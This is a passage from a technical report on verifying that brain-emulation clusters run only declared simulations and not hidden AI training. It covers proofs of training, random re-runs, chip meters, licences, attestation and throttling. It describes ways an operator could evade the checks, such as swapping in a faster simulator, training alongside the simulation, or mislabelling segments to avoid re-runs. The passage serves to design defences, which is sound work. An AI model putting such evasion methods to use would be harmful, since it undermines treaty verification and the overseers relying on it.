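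A more recent system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), checks training while it runs. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates on the trainer's own chips. In a test with a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and used at most 1.11 times the memory. When Liu and Sharma tampered with the training data, the system detected this about as often as theory predicted. The system relies on a sealed program on the trainer's computer, which they assume the trainer cannot forge.

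### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. The operator first commits to the weights and data by publishing fingerprints of them, then writes the computation as a large set of equations and proves that the committed values satisfy all of them. Much of the work is proving sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ rounds of random questions, which almost always expose a false claim. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

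Checking such a proof is quick but producing it is slow. The recent figures in the table come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) both prove fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on to a finished language model and leaves the original weights alone. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. It also reports the figure for Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves ordinary training.

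| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | one fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one fine-tuning step | language model, size not given | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | a finished model's score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
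| Liang and colleagues | a finished model's score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The proofs in the last two rows take little time because they leave out the training. That time does not depend on the number of training steps, but the proofs also do not show what those steps were. The listed times cover the model's main operations rather than a complete proof.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a VeriLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. If the same ratio held for ordinary training, proving the 22-hour run on 256 H100s described earlier would occupy those chips for two and a half years. One reason is that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs use integers of up to about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and for one fine-tuning step of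 a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory over the course of the proof. The amount of computation needed may fall a long way. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training is possible.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. The same is true of brain simulation. For each biological second of the cortical microcircuit, a proof would have to cover two numbers per neuron at every step plus about a billion synaptic events, some 2.5 billion values in all. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which committing to and proving a table of 268 million values took 463 seconds on a server processor. At that rate, one biological second would take about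 72 minutes to prove, compared with 0.27 seconds to simulate on a fast graphics card. A prover running on GPUs should be faster, but this estimate leaves out the work of proving that each spike went to the right neurons.

### What a proof of training leaves out

These methods all concern a particular set of weights, and none shows that the operator trained nothing else. Shavit notes that companies that volunteer transcripts of their large training runs could still have trained other models without disclosing them. An operator who claims to have done no training has no transcript to offer and instead needs to prove that the simulation ran and account for all the chips' time.

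*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. For chips the verifier knows about, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

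The smaller the run that the verifier wants to exclude, the more complete the register has to be. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours. At half of peak speed, a $10^{24}$-FLOP run would use about 562,000 chip-hours, so the operator could rule it out by accounting for a little over 22% of the total. A $10^{22}$-FLOP run would use only 5,600, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.2%.

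The account has to cover what was in the chips' memory and how fast the simulation ran. Even a complete register of hours would not rule out training alongside the simulation.

### Building a proof of simulation

Shavit's design can be adapted to a simulation as follows.

1. Before the run, the operator sends the verifier hashes of the program, the network's wiring and parameters, the starting state and the random seeds.
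2. During the run, the operator logs every input to the network and saves checkpoints at regular intervals, sending the verifier a hash of each one immediately.
3. At random times, the chips also take snapshots of their whole memory.
4. Afterwards, the verifier picks segments at random. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at the start, confirms that it matches the hash, re-runs the program with the logged inputs and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
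5. The verifier treats a sample of the memory snapshots in the same way, re-running from the last checkpoint before each snapshot.

The verifier should pick which segments to re-run only after the operator has recorded the computation, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could simulate only those segments. The verifier also has to read the program, because a training program would pass the re-run test too. The verifier needs controls built into the chips to know that they ran the program it read. Where the network's parameters came from is a separate question.

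A checkpoint has to contain everything that affects the next step, including the state of the random-number generator and any spikes that have left one neuron but not yet reached another. If the synapses are fixed, the operator can save them once and leave them out of later checkpoints. This saves a lot of space because, as Golosio and colleagues note, connections take up far more memory than neurons. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the microcircuit's voltages and currents take up about 0.6 megabytes and its synapses about 2 gigabytes. For a human brain of point neurons, the voltages and currents would take up about 700 gigabytes, and the synapses would account for most of the estimated total of 1 to 3 million gigabytes. If the synapses changed during the run, every checkpoint would have to include them.

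The inputs to a simulated, isolated piece of cortex are easy to record. Many models feed their neurons random background spikes, which the verifier can recreate from the random seed. In the microcircuit, according to Senk and colleagues, a constant current can replace these spikes without making the activity statistics less accurate, which leaves nothing random after the start. Inputs are harder to record for an emulated animal with a virtual body, because what it sees depends on what it does. The operator would have to log its sensory input as it arrived or include the virtual world in the committed program.

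The memory snapshots tie the record to particular chips. Without them, an operator could produce a correct record of the simulation on other machines and use the monitored ones for training. The snapshots can also reveal training that runs alongside the simulation, which re-running a segment would miss because the simulation's results would still be correct. The training would need weights, gradients and optimizer averages in memory, which the declared simulation would not account for. In Shavit's design the chip copies only the regions that hold weights, but here it would have to copy or hash all of its memory.

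The verifier can also compare run times. If a segment took the operator 60 seconds but takes the verifier only 40 on identical chips, the extra 20 seconds need explaining.

Liu and Sharma's system might be adaptable to brain simulation. It accepts any self-contained function that turns one state into the next, provided the function is written in one of two common AI libraries. The Spark simulator uses one of these, JAX. Recording a fingerprint after every 27-microsecond step would be far too slow, but the operator could treat each second of biological time as one update.

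### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction $f$ of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs $k$ segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false, each randomly chosen re-run misses the false ones with probability $1-f$, so the operator escapes all $k$ re-runs with probability $(1-f)^k$. With 5% of segments false and 60 re-runs, that probability is $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%, so the verifier catches the operator about 95% of the time.

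The number of re-runs needed hardly depends on the length of the simulation. A month contains 43,200 one-minute segments, and re-running 60 of them covers 0.14%. The number of re-runs needed does depend on how small a training run the verifier wants to catch. The table is for 1,000 H100s over 30 days and assumes that the operator stopped the simulation to train at half of peak speed.

| Hidden training | Share of chip time | Re-runs for a 95% chance of detection |
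|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 78% | 2 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 7.8% | 37 |
| $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 5% | 59 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 0.78% | 383 |

Two re-runs would therefore probably expose a run that the draft treaty bans outright, but exposing the smallest run that requires inspectors would take nearly 400.

Re-running a minute of the whole cluster would take another cluster of the same size. Re-running one chip's part of the network, using the spikes it received from the other chips, takes less compute. For the macaque model, which puts each brain area on its own GPU, the verifier could re-run a single area. If each sample covered one chip for one minute, 383 samples would take only 6.4 GPU-hours. The operator would have to log the spikes that passed between chips, and the verifier would have to confirm that the spikes one chip received were the ones the others sent. Devices that record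 traffic between chips, which Baker and colleagues discuss, could supply an independent log.

The formula assumes the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. If it recognises only a fraction $d$ of them, $f$ becomes $f \times d$. If $d$ is one half, the same 60 re-runs catch the operator only 78% of the time, and getting back to 95% takes 119 re-runs. $d$ depends on how closely an honest re-run matches the original.

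### Why an honest re-run can diverge

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU delivers many spikes at once, and when several reach the same neuron, the order in which the GPU adds them can vary from run to run. Different chips and software versions can also order or round the calculations differently.

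Most of these differences disappear because the leak in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron pulls the voltage back towards rest, which shrinks any small gap between two runs. But occasionally a neuron is so close to its threshold that a difference of a few millionths of a millivolt determines whether it fires in this step or the next. In the microcircuit, a single shifted spike changes the input to about 3,880 neurons. Some of those neurons may then fire at different times too, and before long spike times can differ throughout the network, even though both runs are correct.

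Simulators differ in how repeatable their results are. The CPU version of NEST is designed to give the same results however the work is divided between computers, as long as the total number of parallel threads stays the same. According to Senk and colleagues, the neuroAIx system of reprogrammable chips can replay a simulation bit for bit, but its spikes match NEST's only statistically. When Golosio and colleagues changed how NEST GPU builds networks, the same seed produced different wiring, so they could compare old and new results only statistically. A verifier should therefore load the saved wiring instead of rebuilding it from the seed.

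An operator who plans for verification can avoid much of the problem. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, provided the total does not overflow. SpiNNaker, a machine built for brain simulation, already uses 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which behave this way. A program can also add its inputs in a fixed order, though this would probably slow it down. The simplest precaution is to re-run the program with the same chip model, software and number of processes.

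If small differences remain, shorter segments help because the differences have less time to grow. The microcircuit's checkpoints are small enough to save ten times per biological second, at about 6 megabytes per second plus any spikes in transit. The verifier could then require nearly all the spikes to match and the voltages to agree within a small tolerance. To set that tolerance, the verifier would run some segments several times on each kind of chip and measure how much the results differ. Comparing states this way would require the saved states, not just their hashes, because changing one bit of a state changes its hash completely.

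### What a looser comparison gives away

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they move a model to a new simulator, and they solve it by comparing statistics. Senk and colleagues recommend comparing three distributions with those from a trusted simulator: the neurons' firing rates, the irregularity of the intervals between each neuron's spikes, and the correlations between neurons' spike counts. They advise covering 15 minutes of biological time, leaving out the first half-second, and averaging over at least ten random seeds.

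Comparing activity statistics works well for researchers who want to know whether their code is right, but it is a weak test of an operator who may be cheating. Senk and colleagues report that the correlation measure in the microcircuit stays the same if every synapse in a group has the group's average strength. A theory that treats whole populations of neurons as units can also reproduce the main statistics of their activity, although only a direct simulation gives the full distributions across neurons. Matching statistics therefore don't show that the operator simulated the declared wiring, which is what distinguishes one emulated brain from another.

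An operator could free up chip time for other work by declaring one simulation program and running a faster one. On the same graphics card, GeNN runs the microcircuit in about 30% less time than NEST GPU, with slightly different background input, and researchers accept both as accurate. A statistical check could therefore pass while 30% of the chip time went to something else. On 1,000 H100s over 30 days, that would be enough for about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training, or 40 times the level at which the draft treaty requires inspectors. Comparing individual spikes over a short segment should reveal the switch.

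Statistical checks also take a lot of computing time for large networks. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating 15 biological minutes would take 16 to 30 hours on 14,012 GPUs, and running the recommended ten seeds would take at least a week. Re-running a tenth of a biological second would take about 7 to 12 seconds once the network was loaded.

### When the saved state describes a person

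For most simulations, confidentiality is a commercial or scientific concern that Shavit's design already addresses. The operator gives the verifier only hashes. The re-runs take place on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. Only the pass or fail result leaves the cluster. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" because rival governments would both have to believe that it doesn't leak.

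A leak would be far more serious if the simulation emulated a particular person. A checkpoint would contain that person's memories, and anyone who obtained it and the program could run the emulation and question it. The input log would record what the person had seen and heard, including conversations with other people. An operator can choose to risk exposing its own trade secrets, but it is much less clear that the operator can accept this risk on the person's behalf.

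Re-running one chip's part of the network would expose less than re-running the whole brain, and the cluster could erase its copy after each check. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid handing over the state at all, if the computation needed to produce it fell far enough. Keeping the state secret would not solve another problem with re-runs. If an emulation is conscious, repeating a minute of the simulation may mean that someone lives through that minute again. A verifier might want to exclude segments in which the person was in pain or distress, but an operator who knew of the exception could falsely label segments as distressing to avoid checks.

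## Controls built into the chip

Re-running saved segments shows that a program produces the results the operator recorded, but the verifier also has to know which program the monitored chips ran. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that could report which program ran or restrict what the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several.

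*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, the flexHEG, which nobody has built in full. It seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which checks the data going in and out and signs statements about what the chip did. The processor can also stop the chip if the work breaks a rule.

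| Mechanism | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Secure meters | Counters that the operator can reset | Counters that the operator cannot reset |
| Signed telemetry | Chips that sign reports about their firmware | Signed usage readings that withstand physical tampering |
| Code attestation | Signed records of the software loaded on one server | The same for a whole cluster |
| Expiring licences | Paid unlocking of features on some Intel processors | Licences tied to an AI chip's secure meters |
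| Traffic limits | Slow cables and network settings | Chips that refuse to talk to unapproved chips |
| Selective slowdown | Similar cache controls on ordinary processors | Controls tested only on a simulated GPU |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the new functions. If work started now, the controls could therefore be in place before a human emulation, which is probably at least a decade away, but they might come too late for the first mouse emulations.

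The operator also has the chips in its own building. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a national government could probably break into the best current enclosures. Opening thousands of them without leaving evidence would be much harder, and verification may require only that tampering be detectable.

### Meters and signed readings

AI chips already count arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data sent to other chips, mainly to help programmers find what slows a program. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that reset only on an authorised event, such as a licence renewal. The meters would also have to keep their totals when the power is off, or the operator could clear them by switching off the chip.

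The meters on a chip running a spiking simulation would show a lot of memory traffic and very little arithmetic. At full memory bandwidth, an H100 moves about $8.7 \times 10^{18}$ bytes in 30 days. The brain models described earlier typically perform 0.2 FLOP per byte, so they would perform $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in that time. Training at 40% of peak would perform $10^{21}$ FLOP over the same period, about 600 times as many.

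A meter could also expose training runs that a power sensor would miss. If an operator spread a $10^{22}$-FLOP run over 1,000 H100s for a month, each chip would draw only about 3 watts more but do $10^{19}$ extra FLOP, about six times the simulation's total. The meter should cover the ordinary cores as well as the tensor cores, because an operator could train on the ordinary cores at up to a fifteenth of the tensor cores' speed.

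A meter that counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, could not separate simulation from training, because a chip waiting for memory uses cycles just as fast as one multiplying matrices. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument that meters should count cycles because they are easy to track and hard to falsify.

To stop the operator from inventing readings, the chip can sign them with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Each reading also needs a time stamp or a fresh random number from the verifier, or the operator could resubmit an old reading. Signing would not make the counter-based classifiers more accurate, so one that mistakes a simulation for training would still do so with signed readings.

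### Licences that expire

A licence in this sense is a signed digital file that lets a particular chip do a set amount of work. When the meter reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence. The file identifies the chip and includes a serial number, so the operator can't use it on another chip or more than once.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) estimates that firmware updates could add licences to existing chips within about a year, though with little resistance to tampering. Ansari is less optimistic and says that licences able to withstand a hostile government need further research.

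A licence for brain simulation could limit arithmetic but not memory traffic, so the chip would not have to detect training. This is an inference from the figures above, not a published proposal. Suppose the licence allowed each H100 $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP a month, the most that a memory-limited simulation at 0.2 FLOP per byte could use. If the operator of 1,000 H100s used the whole allowance for training, reaching $10^{22}$ FLOP would take about six months and reaching $10^{24}$ would take 48 years.

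The allowance is less effective on larger clusters. A cluster of 12,500 H100s, the minimum for a human emulation, could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about two weeks, though $10^{24}$ would still take nearly four years. The allowance would also be too small for some legitimate work. A simulation that treats the network as a dense matrix and runs 300 copies at once could use up its month's allowance in half an hour. Detailed neuron models can also do more arithmetic per byte if their data stays in the chip's cache. The operator would have to apply for a larger licence and explain why, and it would be reasonable for an inspector to look at the code then.

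The effect of an expired licence on a brain simulation depends on how the chip slows down. Ansari describes a proposal in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance. If the chip did this by limiting its tensor cores, an ordinary simulation would hardly slow down. If it slowed its clock instead, the simulation would run about 100 times slower. Because all the chips exchange spikes as the simulation runs, one expired licence could slow the whole network.

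### Attestation of the code

Attestation lets a verifier check which program a chip has loaded. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the program, and the verifier compares that hash with the hash of the version it has read. Current systems do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the operator's other software cannot alter. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the first software loaded, and a temporary key then signs any code or data that follows.

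For a brain simulation, the record would contain the hashes of the simulator, the wiring file and the starting state. It would link the program that inspectors read to the chips that ran it, which the re-run test did not do. But the operator could still run something else outside the protected environment. In early 2025, Nvidia's version was also limited to a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

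A flexHEG could cover the rest of the chip's time. Its guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work, and could combine the receipts into a more general statement. Petrie and colleagues give an example very close to brain simulation, in which someone running non-AI simulations on many chips combines a month's receipts into a single statement that the chips did no AI work. The statement would also cover idle time, so no hours would be unexplained. However, the device would need a rule for what counts as AI, and it is unclear whether an emulated mouse in a virtual maze would count under the draft treaty.

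Petrie and Aarne designed some of the details for AI traffic. To track the total computation behind a result, each chip would attach a log to the data it sends, listing how much work every contributing chip had done. They estimate that the log would take up 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes exchanged in training. For 1,000 chips it would be about 30 kilobytes, or 84 times the size of CerebroSim's average spike message (357 bytes). A version for simulators would have to send the log less often, perhaps once per simulated second.

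Another safeguard could interfere with an emulated animal. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained data from outside the cluster, possibly by seconds, so that separate clusters cannot secretly train a model together. If the animal's virtual body ran on an outside computer, the delay could make the animal react seconds late. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of logged data through immediately, which might be enough for simple senses. Otherwise, the operator could run the virtual world inside the cluster.

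### Limits on traffic between chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to keep chips from forming a large training cluster. A "fixed set" gives a group of chips fast links to one another and only slow links to anything outside. A cap that a regulator can adjust limits how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Encryption could enforce either limit, since a chip without the right key could not read the data.

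A mouse emulation might fit inside one fixed set of 16 to 32 chips, where the limit on links between sets would not affect it. A larger simulation would have to send spikes over those slow links, which one American proposal would limit to 1 gigabyte a second. In the earlier example of 230 million neurons, every chip receives about 7 gigabytes of spikes per biological second, so the simulation could run at no more than about a seventh of real time.

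The same limit would slow conventional training even more. In the earlier example, each chip must combine 14 gigabytes of gradients per step, which would take at least 14 seconds at this rate, while the calculation takes only 1.3. But AI developers are learning to train with less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with similar results, which would reduce the 14 seconds to about 0.14. Training can still work when chips average their results less often, but a simulated neuron must receive each spike on time. A traffic limit could therefore restrict brain simulation more than AI training.

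According to Ansari, nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. For brain simulation, any such analysis should also measure the delay that encryption adds to small messages.

### Slowing one kind of work

A chip could also slow some kinds of work while others carry on almost normally. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026 by Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton University, describes four controls meant to do this. They are intended as a less drastic response to a misbehaving AI model than switching off the chip, and they rely on other systems to detect the misbehaviour.

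Three of the controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share and that sits between them and the main memory. One shrinks the cache, another delays requests to it, and the third limits how often it replies. The fourth control restricts access to "shared memory", a small working area inside each core. Ma and colleagues tested the controls on a software model of an A100, using the matrix multiplications that dominate language-model inference. The table shows how much speed each phase lost when they cut a resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times as long.

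| Control | Reading a prompt | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Slower L2 replies | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once and reuses data from the cache, so a smaller cache slows it down. It also has enough other calculations to fill the wait when a memory request is delayed. When it writes an answer, it does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the cores sit idle while they wait for data.

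A spiking simulation does even less arithmetic per byte, so the longer delay could slow it too, though this is an inference because Ma and colleagues did not test one. Limited memory bandwidth alone also does not make a program sensitive to delay. In their tests, attention, one part of answer-writing, was limited by memory bandwidth but was far less sensitive to delay than the matrix multiplications. A chip can hide a delay if it has enough independent requests to work on in the meantime.

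The size of the network probably matters for this reason. The cortical microcircuit delivers about 96,000 spikes to synapses per step, but an A100 can keep about 221,000 threads (separate streams of instructions) in progress, so many threads would be idle during the delay. In the largest network Golosio and colleagues simulated, each chip would have about 2 million deliveries per step if the neurons fired eight times a second. That is roughly nine per thread, which should hide much more of the delay. The control might therefore slow a small simulation badly and a large one only a little.

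Ma and colleagues tested six programs other than language models, including scientific computing programs. The controls generally slowed these much less than the AI work they targeted. The exception was FDTD3d, which updates a three-dimensional grid step by step and depends heavily on shared memory. A brain simulation also moves forward in time, but it sends spikes to scattered addresses, while each grid point in FDTD3d needs data only from known neighbours. The results are encouraging for scientific computing in general, but they provide little evidence of how much the controls would slow brain simulators.

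For a cluster that is allowed to run simulations but not training, shrinking the cache looks more useful than adding delay. Training multiplies large matrices, as prompt-reading does, so a smaller cache should slow both by a similar amount. A simulation's synapse data is usually far too big for the full cache already, but a smaller cache might slow access to its input buffers. If the microcircuit stores 50 time steps of future input, the buffers take up about 15 megabytes, which fits in an A100's 40-megabyte cache but not in one an eighth that size.

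Even an 80% slowdown would only delay a banned training run. The 12,500 H100s that could finish the run in 45 hours would need a little over nine days.

### Blocking training or approving simulators

A permit for brain emulation could let the chip run either anything that does not look like training or only simulators that the verifier has approved.

Nvidia has tried the first approach on a different workload. In 2021 it sold graphics cards that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Nvidia soon released a driver that accidentally disabled the limiter on the first of these cards, and by May 2022 mining software could run at full speed on most of the others. Ethereum mining was also easier to restrict than AI training, because miners all had to run the same published algorithm, while AI developers can change theirs.

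This design lets honest researchers change their code as often as they like without asking anyone. But a new neuron model or a faster way of delivering spikes changes the readings, so the chip might mistakenly stop a program that ran the day before, and the researcher may not know why. Nobody can say how often this would happen until someone tests the classifiers on brain simulators. Petrie and Aarne suggest that someone who does not want to reveal the blocked program could submit a small harmless example that triggers the same mistake, though making one could take days. Slowing the chip instead of stopping it would make false alarms less disruptive, but an evader could also keep adjusting a training program until it passed.

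If the verifier approves code in advance, it doesn't have to guess from the readings what a chip is running. Petrie and colleagues mention that authorities could sign "commonly run simulations" as safe, so that chips would run them even without a licence. This suits a standard benchmark, but a research group may change its program several times a day, and changing even one character changes the hash, so each version would need new approval. If 500 researchers each submitted ten changes a week and each change took an hour to read, the verifier would need 125 full-time inspectors. The researchers would also have to wait for approval before they could test a correction.

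The verifier could approve a simulator once and treat the wiring, synapse strengths and inputs as data. Researchers could then change most of an experiment freely. That works well for a simulator with a fixed set of neuron models, but GeNN generates new GPU code from each model's equations, so a new equation means a new program. The verifier would have to approve GeNN's code generator and every kind of program it can produce. Approving a general library such as JAX, which Spark runs on, would be too permissive because JAX can also train AI models. Approved simulators may also be able to learn, which is a separate problem.

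The operator could declare each calculation instead of getting the whole program approved. Petrie and Aarne explain that a plan written in advance cannot describe work whose path depends on the data, and in a simulation the next additions depend on which neurons have just fired. The dense-matrix version follows a fixed plan, but it is also the most likely to be mistaken for training.

The operator could declare the calculations as they happen. For AI work, Petrie and Aarne assume about ten declarations, or 10 kilobytes, a second. GeNN launches four GPU programs per 27-microsecond step, which would require about 148,000 declarations, or 148 megabytes, a second for every chip. Because the simulator repeats the same few programs, a much smaller log could work, but someone would have to design it.

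Researchers could avoid much of the delay by developing their code on small clusters. The draft treaty exempts clusters within its 16-H100 limit from monitoring, and Petrie and colleagues would also let small clusters run without detailed checks. A team could test changes on a fly-sized network on such a cluster and submit the code only when it was ready for a large run. Some faults appear only at full scale, so the verifier would still need a quick way to approve corrections.

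Someone also has to control the list of approved programs. Petrie and colleagues warn that if individual states could approve their own programs, they could undermine the shared rules. Approvals that nobody can withdraw are also risky, because a flaw in an approved simulator might be discovered only years later. Time-limited approvals from several governments would reduce both risks but would mean more paperwork for researchers.

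Whether an arithmetic allowance or code approval is the better choice depends on the size of the cluster. On a mouse-scale cluster, an allowance would make a large training run impractical and let researchers change their code freely. A human-scale cluster could do much more with the same allowance per chip, and its runs would be long and expensive enough that waiting for code approval would add relatively little to the cost.

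## Simulations that learn while they run

A brain simulator that a verifier has read and approved may still be able to learn. Brains store lasting memories largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, so an emulation with fixed synapses could react to events but would soon forget them. Zanichelli and colleagues write that an emulation connected to a body must capture how the brain changes over time, but their survey covers the subject only briefly.

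A plasticity rule is a formula for changing a synapse's strength while the simulation runs. Some rules respond only to the timing of spikes, while others closely approximate AI training. The closer a rule comes to AI training, the better it tends to train useful models, but some intermediate rules produce few signs of training that a verifier could recognise from sensor data.

### Learning from spike timing

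The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when they fire in the opposite order. *A framework for plasticity implementation on the SpiNNaker neural architecture* gives the standard form. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, the strength $w$ changes by

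$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The constants $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the change, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly it shrinks as the time between the spikes grows.

*Plastic Arbor*, a framework for simulating plasticity, avoids comparing every pair of spikes by using traces, which are numbers that jump when a neuron fires and then decay. If the sender's trace is $x$ and the receiver's is $y$, the synapse's weight rises by $A_+x$ when the receiver fires and falls by $A_-y$ when the sender fires.

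Suppose a synapse's weight starts at 0.5000, with $A_+ = 0.010$ and $A_- = 0.012$. Each spike raises its neuron's trace by 1, and both traces decay with a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

- At 0 milliseconds the sender fires. The receiver's trace is zero, so the synapse stays at 0.5000.
- At 10 milliseconds the receiver fires. The sender's trace has decayed to $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, so the synapse gains 0.0061 and reaches 0.5061.
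- At 40 milliseconds the sender fires again. The receiver's trace has decayed to $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$, so the synapse loses 0.0027 and ends at 0.5034.

The update uses no target and no measure of error. It also needs almost no extra storage, because the traces are stored per neuron, and a brain model has thousands of times more synapses than neurons.

Memory traffic rises more, by a factor of about 2.6. According to *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, a program needs to change a weight only when one of its two neurons fires. In the cortical microcircuit, that happens about 6.4 times per biological second for each synapse. Delivering a spike through a fixed synapse moves about 15 bytes. With STDP, the program also reads the receiving neuron's trace and writes back the new weight, which adds 8 bytes. When the receiving neuron fires, the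 program has to find and adjust each of its incoming synapses, which moves roughly 16 more bytes per synapse. The program does only about five operations for those 39 bytes, or 0.13 FLOP per byte. That is less than 1/2,000 of the level that would keep an H100's tensor cores busy.

### Learning from rewards

Spikes last milliseconds, but an animal may not find out for seconds whether an action paid off. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review evidence for how the brain might bridge the gap. When two neurons fire together, the synapse between them sets a temporary flag, called an eligibility trace. The synapse changes only if another signal, such as reward or surprise, arrives before the flag fades. In symbols,

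$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\frac{e}{\tau_e} + \text{(changes from STDP)}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,M(t)\,e$$

where $e$ is the eligibility trace, $M$ the reward signal and $\eta$ the learning rate. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because it combines the sender's activity, the receiver's activity and the reward. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, add that the third factor can also control when a brain forms new memories.

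In the earlier example, the three spikes would now leave the synapse at 0.5000 and its eligibility trace at about 0.0032. If the trace decays with a time constant of one second, it falls to 0.0012 after another second. A brief reward at that moment would raise the synapse to 0.5012, and a punishment of the same size would lower it to 0.4988.

The rule needs one more number per synapse, or 1.2 gigabytes for the microcircuit. The physical signal it produces depends on how the program handles a reward. If the program waits until a synapse's next spike to update it, the extra work blends into the rest of the simulation. If it updates every synapse at once, an H100 with its memory full of synapses would take about 26 milliseconds, and every chip in the cluster would do this at the same time. These bursts would follow rewards rather than occur at regular intervals, as optimizer updates do.

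Franco and Gershenson used a three-factor rule to teach a spiking network to balance a pole on a moving cart. The network had two groups of 320 neurons, one to push the cart left and one to push it right, and it received a single penalty at the end of each failed attempt. Of 25 networks, 16 mastered the task within about 40 to 80 attempts, compared with 100 to 200 for modern deep-learning methods. Six never became stable in 1,000 attempts.

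### Approximating the gradient

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, introduced e-prop, which approximates gradient descent in networks whose neurons connect in loops. They proved that the gradient of the error $E$ for the synapse from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is a sum over time steps:

$$\frac{dE}{dw_{ji}} = \sum_t L_j^t\,e_{ji}^t$$

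The eligibility trace $e_{ji}^t$ measures how the synapse affects whether neuron $j$ fires, and the program can update it as the simulation moves forward. The learning signal $L_j^t$ measures how the neuron's spikes affect the error. Its exact value depends on what the rest of the network does later, so e-prop replaces it with the error at the outputs now:

$$L_j^t = \sum_k B_{jk}\,(y_k^t - y_k^{*t})$$

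Here $y_k$ is what output $k$ produced, $y_k^*$ is what it should have produced, and the weights $B_{jk}$ can be random. At each step the synapse changes by $-\eta L_j^t e_{ji}^t$. With a learning signal of 0.5, a trace of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, it weakens by 0.001.

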